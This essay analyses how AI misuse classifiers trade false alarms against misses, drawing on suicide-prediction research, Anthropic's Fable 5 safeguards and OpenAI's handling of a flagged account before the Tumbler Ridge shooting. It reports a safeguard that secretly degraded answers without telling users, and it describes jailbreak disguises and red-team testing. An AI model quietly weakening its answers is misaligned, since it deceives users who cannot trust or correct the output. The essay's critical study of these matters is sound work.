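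The base rate doesn't appear in the rule. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the population's risk, the precision needed for phone calls stayed between 0.77% and 0.81%, but the sensitivity needed to reach that precision went from 34% at half the risk to 8% at double the risk. A rarer harm therefore makes the required precision harder to reach, but doesn't justify accepting a lower one.

Three published models had sensitivities of 26% to 48% at the same false positive rate, which was enough to justify phone calls and, in some cases, therapy. Ross and colleagues recommend only pilot programmes, because most evidence on these interventions comes from people who sought help in an emergency department, often after an attempt. If phone calls worked half as well for patients a model had flagged, the precision needed would double to 1.6%.

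*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, which defends such models, describes a similar result from England. OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness, could save money if services offered more intensive care to people whose predicted risk is above 1%. The article also warns that staff can start to ignore alarms when false ones are frequent.

### What happened when a health system used one

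Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model in its REACH VET programme to score patients' suicide risk every month and flag the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018.

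| Average per month | All patients | Flagged patients | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,277,109 | 6,276 | | |
| Suicides within 30 days | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 98.1% |
| Suicides or attempts within 30 days | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The flagged patients were 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the others, but the group was too small to include many of those who died. Even if the flagged group had included all 179 patients who died, the precision would have been only 2.8%. The 0.05% precision isn't comparable with Ross and colleagues' thresholds because those cover a full year.

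The programme could identify more of the patients who will die by suicide if it flagged more people. Ross and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 26% for a VA model at a false positive rate of 5%. But at that rate, the programme would have to contact about 314,000 patients a month instead of 6,276.

Measuring the programme's effect is difficult because patients enter the top 0.1% when they are doing badly, and many would improve anyway. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared flagged patients with those ranked just below them, and with similar groups from before the programme. After flagging, the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points in the top group and 4 in the group below. In the earlier groups, it fell by 7 and 3 points. The programme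 therefore appears to have reduced the share by an additional 2 points, (10 − 4) − (7 − 3).

Adjusting for age and sex raised this estimate to 5 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions, completed slightly more appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan. These benefits depended on staff follow-up. Clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in the first month and 86% by the end of 2018, when they reached about 61%.

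The programme has had no detectable effect on deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years. At two years, the estimated suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme, but the true effect could plausibly have ranged from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would have required about 1.4 million patients. The researchers suggest the programme may work less well for men, who make up a larger share of people who die by suicide than of people who survive an attempt.

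An AI company would find it even harder to show that a filter prevents catastrophes. It could count milder outcomes instead, such as blocked attempts to get forbidden answers. But the VA's results show that an improvement in a milder outcome doesn't guarantee an improvement in the most serious one.

### Groups that a model misses

A model can perform acceptably on average but fail for some groups. In 2021, Coley and colleagues tested two models on visits to mental health specialists. MDedge reports that one model identified 41% of suicides among White patients, 7% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and 3% among Black patients. A clinic that offered help only to flagged patients would miss most of the people in these groups who needed it. According to Psychiatric News (2021), the researchers explained that models built on health records may be less accurate for people with poorer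 access to care.

Not every study finds racial gaps in error rates. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* found similar error rates for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who took opioids. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some models identified none of the suicide attempts among Black patients, but one of its test sets included a single Black patient who had attempted suicide. Each subgroup contains even fewer cases of a rare outcome than the full sample, which makes such comparisons unreliable.

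A small group can also receive a large share of the flags. Harris and colleagues found that veterans who had recently been in contact with the courts, police or prisons made up 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of those flagged. Flags for this group were right slightly more often than average, with a precision of 6.8% for suicides and attempts combined, so the group's higher flag rate reflected a higher risk.

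The VA has since revised its model. Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reports criticism that the first version used male veterans as its baseline and ignored military sexual trauma. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version includes sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Removing race doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, since patient records may still contain less information for some groups.

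Models can also lose accuracy in a new setting. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a model on 77,973 patients as they received care. Its performance varied between clinical settings, and the researchers advise recalibrating such models before using them somewhere new.

### Matching the response to the precision

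Ross and colleagues' rule also applies to output filters. A filter must be more precise if its response burdens the user more or prevents less harm. If closing an account burdens a legitimate user 100 times as much as refusing one answer, and prevents the same amount of harm, it requires 100 times the precision. The invented company's precision of one in 530 could justify a second check or a weaker answer, but would hardly justify closing an account.

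A filter can't simply adopt the 1% or 2% that Ross and colleagues found acceptable, because a wrongly flagged patient at least gets an offer of help. Even in medicine, flagging may do more harm than it appears to, since Ross and colleagues had no data on whether it stigmatizes primary care patients.

Most suicides occur outside the highest-risk group because so many more people are in the lower-risk groups. A filter with a sensitivity of 45%, the pooled figure for suicide prediction, would likewise let through more than half of catastrophic exchanges. A low risk rating is a poor reason to send a patient home without care, and a low filter score is a poor reason to relax other protections, such as training the AI model itself to refuse dangerous requests.

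## What do false alarms cost legitimate users?

False alarms give legitimate users weaker answers and interrupt their work. People whose work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security testers, bear most of the burden. Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with filters that the company knew would block many harmless requests.

### A deliberately broad filter

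On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fired, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

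The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at scientific work. In one test, they predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. At launch, Anthropic said that "most" biology and chemistry requests would fall back to Opus 4.8. In August, it described the launch setting as blocking "almost all biology queries".

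Many of the requests the filter blocked were in its safety margin, which consists of probably benign requests that it blocks on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave the cybersecurity filter a much larger margin than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests and gives some protection against jailbreaks.

Suppose a dangerous request scores 0.80 and an ordinary biology question scores 0.30. An attacker disguises the dangerous request, which lowers its score to 0.45. A filter with a threshold of 0.50 lets the disguised request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 blocks it, but also blocks the ordinary question. Anthropic adds that many jailbreaks are narrow, so an attacker who gets slightly past a wide margin often gets answers only to harmless requests.

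Anthropic accepted so many false alarms because waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. With the broad filter, programmers and analysts could use the new model at once, while biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, which they would have been using anyway.

That argument is good if the alternative was no release at all. It doesn't help someone whose long task in Fable 5 was interrupted halfway, and it gets weaker the longer the block lasts. The broad biology filter stayed in place for about two months, though Fable 5 was available for only about 40 of those days.

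### What changed between June and November

The gap began on June 12, when the US government put export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

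Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use it doesn't intend to block.

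The extra false alarms seem to have added little direct protection, because the filter sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Blocking the technique might still have been worthwhile if attackers could have extended it to flaws that only Fable 5 could find, but Anthropic reported no sign of that. The new classifier was also part of Anthropic's response to the export controls, so without it users might have waited longer to get the model back.

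In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic said its testing showed about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, which by then went to the newer Opus 5. People could now expect help with understanding symptoms, interpreting lab results and learning biology, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

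Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic said the new model's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, despite the new model's wide safety margin, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

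By late November, Anthropic had stopped relying on a broad filter to release new models early. Its chief executive set out several voluntary safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

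Johnson's article conflates this pause with a six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. That delay applies to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't say whether the classifiers missed too much misuse or blocked too much legitimate work. If misses were the only problem, Anthropic could have widened the safety margin again, as it did in June. The pause suggests that it no longer considered a wider margin enough, or that it thought a wider margin would burden users too much.

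### What the published figures measure

Anthropic's figures for Fable all count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% (June) | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered |
| Over 99% (June) | Cases of one known jailbreak technique that the new classifier blocked |
| About 85% fewer (August) | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's testing |
| About 60% fewer (September) | Cybersecurity interventions per session, for some users |

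None of these figures is a false positive rate. The first is an average over all users, so it can hide a very high rate for a few of them. Suppose 3 of every 100 sessions involve biology and 90% of those trigger a fallback, while only 1% of the other 97 do. The overall rate is then 3.7%, which is under 5%, but a biologist triggers a fallback in nine of every ten sessions.

Very different classifiers could also produce the 85% figure. Suppose the old filter blocked all of 1,000 biology requests and the new one blocks 150. The new filter's false positive rate depends on how many of the 1,000 requests Anthropic meant to block and how many of those the new filter still catches.

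| Requests it should block | Of these, still blocked | Harmless requests still blocked | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 of 900 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 20 | 130 of 980 | 13% | 0% |
| 100 | 15 | 135 of 900 | 15% | 85% |

The last row shows what would happen if Anthropic switched off 85% of its alarms at random. Anthropic surely did better, since it retrained the classifier and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But it published no miss rate alongside the 85% figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from letting more through.

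In June, Anthropic published more evidence about misses, at least for cybersecurity. It reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests an outside partner tried, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Participants in a jailbreak reward programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Similar tests of the biology classifier before and after the August update would show whether the looser filter was also easier to get past.

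Reports disagree about what the September figure measures. Axios describes a 60% fall in interventions, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* describes a 60% fall in false positives. The two would be nearly the same if almost every intervention were a false positive. But Anthropic defines a false positive as blocking a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", and it intends the classifier to block some legitimate work. A security tester with a client's permission to break into a network is a legitimate user, but blocking that tester counts as correct.

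Suppose a filter blocks 100 requests from legitimate users, 70 by mistake and 30 because they are professional work that the company has decided to block. Only the 70 are false positives in Anthropic's sense. If those fall by 60%, the filter still blocks 28 requests by mistake and all 30 professional requests, so the total falls by 42% with no improvement for the professionals.

### Who pays, and how

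How much users lose in a fallback depends on the task. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Someone asking about a blood test therefore loses little when Opus answers instead, but a team designing a protein could lose a great deal.

Long tasks are more likely to set off a false alarm because an AI agent may go through hundreds of exchanges on one job. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges, independently of one another, a task of 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. For a task of 1,000 exchanges, the chance is 39%. In practice the flags would cluster, so a programmer working on login software might be interrupted repeatedly and one working on a photo album hardly ever. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests from various users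 tripped the safeguards, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Such an interruption can waste the work already done as well as the blocked step.

Some users respond to false alarms by turning to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one founder's impression, and a routing company benefits when developers use several models. But users did have alternatives for some tasks. In Anthropic's own tests, several models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the flaws in Amazon's report. If a defender and an attacker can both take a blocked request to another model, the block delays the defender slightly and prevents little harm.

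False alarms also affect some users more than others. The Google DeepMind probe for cyberattacks, for example, flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary short requests. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce some of this gap if it saw only the text, because a question about breaking into a server is more likely than a question about cooking to come from an attacker. Legitimate security testers are blocked more often because attackers ask similar questions, even though this doesn't make the testers any more dangerous.

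Dialect can have a similar effect with less justification. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The human raters who labelled the training data had made the same mistake. Those classifiers looked for offensive language, so the result may not carry over to weapons filters. But a weapons filter also learns from examples labelled by people or models, and if most of its harmless examples are in standard English, it could mistake unfamiliar phrasing for an attempt to disguise a harmful request.

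### What over-refusal benchmarks can and can't show

Researchers measure false alarms with over-refusal benchmarks, which are collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, published in 2023, has 250 safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe requests. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 such requests written by language models, and a harder set of about 1,000 that several large models had refused.

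Recent false-alarm rates still vary widely. In Hu's 2026 tests, the share of harmless items flagged ranged from under 4% for one guard model to 85% for one general model.

A filter's refusal rate on a benchmark doesn't estimate how often it blocks ordinary users. The hard subset of OR-Bench contains requests chosen because models refused them, so a system that refuses a fifth of them may refuse almost nothing in ordinary use. XSTest is also too small to measure low refusal rates. Even if a system answers all 250 safe requests, its true refusal rate on similar requests could be as high as about 1.2%.

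A more basic limitation of XSTest is that many of its requests test whether a model overreacts to a word such as "kill". Fable 5's filter instead blocked real biology questions because of their topic, so a model could do well on XSTest and still be useless to a virologist.

A more useful test for a filter like this would collect real requests from each affected profession, have experts label them, and report the results separately. It wouldn't need to be huge. If a filter flagged none of 299 harmless requests from clinicians, the company could be 95% confident that its false positive rate for such requests was below 1%. The test would also include unsafe requests for contrast, as XSTest does, because a filter that allows everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones.

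### Falling back instead of refusing

Anthropic calls an answer from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5, and that must be true for most people. How much the user loses depends on how much better Fable 5 is at the task. A student who asks how vaccines work will get nearly the same explanation from either model, but someone trying to design a virus will get much less help from Opus 4.8, which is the purpose of the fallback.

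However, a scientist working on gene therapy loses just as much, because the legitimate work needs the same abilities. Fallback therefore protects casual users much better than professionals. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for biology should have reduced the loss for both. But each time the company improves the fallback model, it has to check again that the new one can't give dangerous help.

### Telling users or hiding it

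At launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that gave users no notice. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, the kind of work that Anthropic's competitors do. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it would avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break the company's terms.

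Researchers objected, and within about two days Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in the system card, the document in which it describes a model's tests and safeguards. Fortune found it there, as did Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* states that the model's documentation hadn't disclosed it. Even with the disclosure, a user couldn't tell whether the restriction had affected a particular answer.

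Quietly weakening an answer does more damage than an ordinary false alarm. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, but one who sees no notice may trust the weakened answer or spend days looking for a mistake in their own code. Engadget reports that researchers worried about having paid for such answers. These errors are also hard for the company to find because the affected users don't know they have anything to report. Even if only 0.03% of requests are affected, everyone who does similar work has reason to doubt the answers they get.

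It's hard to see why interventions on model development needed more secrecy than those on hacking and biological weapons, for which Anthropic showed notices from the start. The main argument for hiding an intervention is that attackers can change a request a little at a time until the notice disappears, but this applies at least as strongly to hacking and biological weapons. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and it restarted or went back a step whenever the filter blocked it.

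Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credits Anthropic with a quick reversal but argues that it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the notices telling users about blocks but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

### Checking who is asking

As Anthropic writes, whether professional work is legitimate often depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. Verification gives the filter some of that information.

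In a hypothetical month, a company receives 10,000 requests about virology, 10 of them malicious. It then verifies the professionals, who send 9,000 of the requests, including 1 of the malicious ones.

| Group | Requests | Malicious | Risk per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Verified professionals | 9,000 | 1 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 111 |

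The company can now use a higher threshold for the verified group, so most legitimate users get better service. But legitimate users who aren't verified are worse off. If an unverified student asks the same question as before, it now comes from a group with nine times the average risk, so a company that follows the expected-cost rule would treat it more strictly.

At launch, Anthropic's cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Lifting only the safeguards that block a person's work limits the damage if that person turns out to be malicious or loses control of the account. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access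 to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

People at established institutions will probably find it easiest to prove who they are. Independent researchers and scientists in countries with less familiar institutions may wait longer, even if their work is just as legitimate. Identity is also difficult to check. In June, Anthropic had to shut out all its users because it couldn't verify their nationality. A credential shows where someone works, which is weak evidence of how they intend to use a particular answer.

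### Narrower rules and appeals

Narrower rules help people who can't get verified. The August rewrite narrowed the biology rules by spelling out benign uses, which helped patients and students without requiring them to prove anything. But attackers can read the same distinctions. If the rules allow questions about interpreting lab results, an attacker may present a dangerous experiment as a lab report. Each new exception therefore needs testing by people trying to abuse it, as well as comments from experts who want to use it.

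Appeals could correct individual mistakes and show the company where its rules are too broad. Anthropic has a formal channel on HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, for people who find a way past the cyber classifier, and it invites feedback from users in general. It also keeps traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives, so reviewers would usually still have the exchange. This retention is a drawback for customers with confidential data. ITPro reports that Anthropic plans to let businesses store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, so reviewers may need a customer's help to examine a mistake.

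Appeals take too long to help a user whose task has been interrupted, and low base rates make them hard to judge well. The invented company flags 50,095 exchanges, of which 95 are catastrophic. If 2% of legitimate users and 2% of dangerous users appeal their flags, reviewers receive about 1,000 appeals from the first group and 2 from the second. A reviewer could approve every appeal without reading it and be right 99.8% of the time, while approving both appeals from dangerous users.

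## When should a flag lead to human review or a report to the police?

A flag should lead to human review, a ban or a police report only when the risk of harm justifies the damage that step could do to a user who meant no harm. Police reports require the strongest evidence because a needless one usually does the most damage. A company also can't send reviewers more flags than they have time to read. OpenAI had to make these decisions about a ChatGPT account whose owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

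### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flags. Classifiers and other automated tools scan what users write and do. When these tools flag an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on for investigation. Investigators then assess the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal.

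The company can also contact someone close to the user. If a teenager with a linked parental account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents without showing them the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), adults can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver to receive a similar alert.

| Step | What the company has to believe | What a mistake does to a harmless user |
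|---|---|---|
| Human review | The conversation may break the rules or show a risk | A stranger reads private messages |
| Ban | The user broke the rules | The user loses the account |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | The user may be in serious distress | Someone the user knows learns of it |
| Police report | The user poses an imminent and credible risk to others | Police may question or arrest the user |

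Under the expected-cost rule, each step needs its own threshold. A review doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it gives the company better information before taking a harsher step.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced some milder steps. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Ending a chat affects a user less than a ban does, so it can have a lower threshold, and no reviewer has to read the chat first. But it could cut off someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts and wants help.

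### How many flags can people read?

Suppose the invented company receives its 50,095 flags in one month. If each review takes 10 minutes and a reviewer works six hours a day for 20 days, one person can handle 720 flags, so the company needs about 70 reviewers. The lower threshold from earlier, with a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, would produce about 500,000 flags, and the company would need nearly 700 reviewers to find three more catastrophic exchanges.

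If there are too few reviewers, the queue grows. With 1,000 new flags a day and time to read 900, reviewers have a backlog of 3,000 after 30 days. If they read flags in order, a new one then waits more than three days, which is too long for an imminent threat. Reading the highest scores first helps only if the scores reflect urgency, not just confidence that a text breaks a rule. A second classifier could shorten the queue, but it would discard some real threats before anyone saw them.

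In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described the people who review threats to others as a "small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A lower detection threshold would put the reviewers further behind unless the company also hired more people or made its classifiers more precise.

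### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then opened fire at her former school. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports eight people killed and 27 wounded. The attacker also killed herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that reviewers considered both a ban and a police report. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees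 discussed whether to tell the police.

The classifier therefore worked in June, and a lower detection threshold wouldn't have changed the decision, because the case didn't meet the final threshold for reporting a user to the police. A lower detection threshold might have helped later, after the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban can make a dangerous user harder to follow, since a new account has no history.

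O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for police reports more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible imminent risk. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detection systems, improve its detection of returning users and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

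The letter came 16 days after the attack, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the company seems to have begun loosening them before the attack. She didn't mention reviewing older cases under the new criteria. If those criteria were in force before February, rechecking banned accounts might have brought this one back to a reviewer in time. A company that lowers a threshold should also recheck recent cases against it.

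Thirty complaints by people who were at the school, described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), give a different account of the decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and urged the company to tell the police, but that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part.

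British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on September 21. The province also alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders didn't act, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

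The remedy depends on which account is right. If OpenAI's is, reviewers applied the threshold as written and it was too strict for this case. If the allegations are right, the investigators thought the case was serious enough to report, and the fault lay in who had the final say, which lowering the threshold wouldn't fix. The conversations themselves might help show which account is right, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them with the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

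### What one missed attack can show

Someone OpenAI had decided not to report went on to kill, but the attack doesn't show how many harmless people OpenAI would report to the police if it lowered its threshold. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed and didn't report, and how many of those users harmed no one. OpenAI hasn't published these numbers.

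Suppose the company reports every account that looks like this one, and the police stop half of the attacks they hear about in advance.

| Similar accounts for each attacker | Harmless people reported for each attack prevented |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1,998 |
| 100,000 | 199,998 |

Most people would accept the first trade and few would accept the last. The Tumbler Ridge attack is compatible with all three.

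Even if we knew how many similar accounts there were, the risk of an attack would still be very uncertain. If one user out of 1,000 went on to attack, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. That range probably overstates the risk, because people are examining these accounts only because one of the users attacked. Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was, as in Sax and colleagues' triage study.

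A single case can still expose a weak criterion. People who plan violence have no reason to tell a chatbot the date, so a rule that requires a date will miss some of them. Dropping the rule will catch more attackers, but the drawbacks can't be judged without counting the other accounts affected.

### The case for a lower bar

Supporters of a lower bar can argue that a mass shooting is so much worse than a needless police report that even a small risk is worth reporting. Suppose one attack is as bad as 10,000 needless reports, and a report prevents half of attacks. The company should then report any user whose risk is above about one in 5,000. It still needs to know the base rate, because it should report accounts like this one if one in 1,000 leads to an attack, but not if one in 100,000 does.

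The word "imminent" is also open to criticism. It suits an emergency call, but police have more time to investigate a plan when the attack is months away. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the flag, so it is hard to call the risk in June 2025 imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI says it would now report the account, yet its policy still uses the word, so users can't easily tell how near a danger has to be for the company to report it.

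Police can also act as a second check, because they may know about earlier calls to an address or guns in the home, which a company can't see. This is a reason to send them less certain cases, provided they have the staff to check each one and don't treat a report as proof.

Depner (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it looked like OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. Whether it could have depends on what the police would have done with a report, and whether that would still have made a difference eight months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for all AI companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case exposes the risks of letting companies regulate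 themselves.

A common threshold would make it harder for a company to choose one that suits its reputation. But if the law punished missed threats and not false alarms, companies would probably report too many people.

### What a wrong report costs

Every review exposes private messages, whether or not the user is dangerous. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and work in secure systems. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) found that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. That work is separate from safety review, but users worried about who reads their chats may not see much difference.

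A police report can lead to someone being detained before a court has decided their case. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

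If the lawyer is right about the messages, investigators saw only half of each exchange. The replies might have shown whether the man was planning a crime or, for instance, writing fiction. The report led to him spending 54 days in custody. He may be innocent, but if he is guilty, the report may have saved a child's life.

Fear of a police visit could also stop people from seeking help. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The same concern applies to people who confess violent thoughts and want to be talked out of them. Users who stop confiding in the chatbot stop producing flags, so a lower threshold for police reports could reduce the number of flags while leaving more people without help. Nobody could detect this effect from OpenAI's published counts.

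### Two hundred reports without a baseline

In a post on October 30, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or about 15 a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February, which works out to roughly one referral a week for every 60 million users.

The number of reports is little help in judging whether the threshold is right. As Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out, the post gives no outcomes, locations or figures for earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of reports, or what share of the reports concerned real threats. OpenAI wrote that the reports help disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one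 about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two examples that OpenAI picked from more than 200 reports can't establish how precise the reports are, especially since one of the accused denies guilt.

OpenAI sends far more reports about child exploitation than about planned violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child exploitation reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. Those reports mostly concern something a user has already uploaded or written, whereas a report about planned violence is a prediction. The law also requires companies to report child exploitation, so they have less choice about the threshold.

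OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't promised to include reports by country or the number of banned accounts. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many cases OpenAI investigated, how many it reported and how many the police confirmed. They would also need some follow-up of the cases OpenAI didn't report, since any attackers it missed would be among them.

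### How common are signs of suicide and psychosis?

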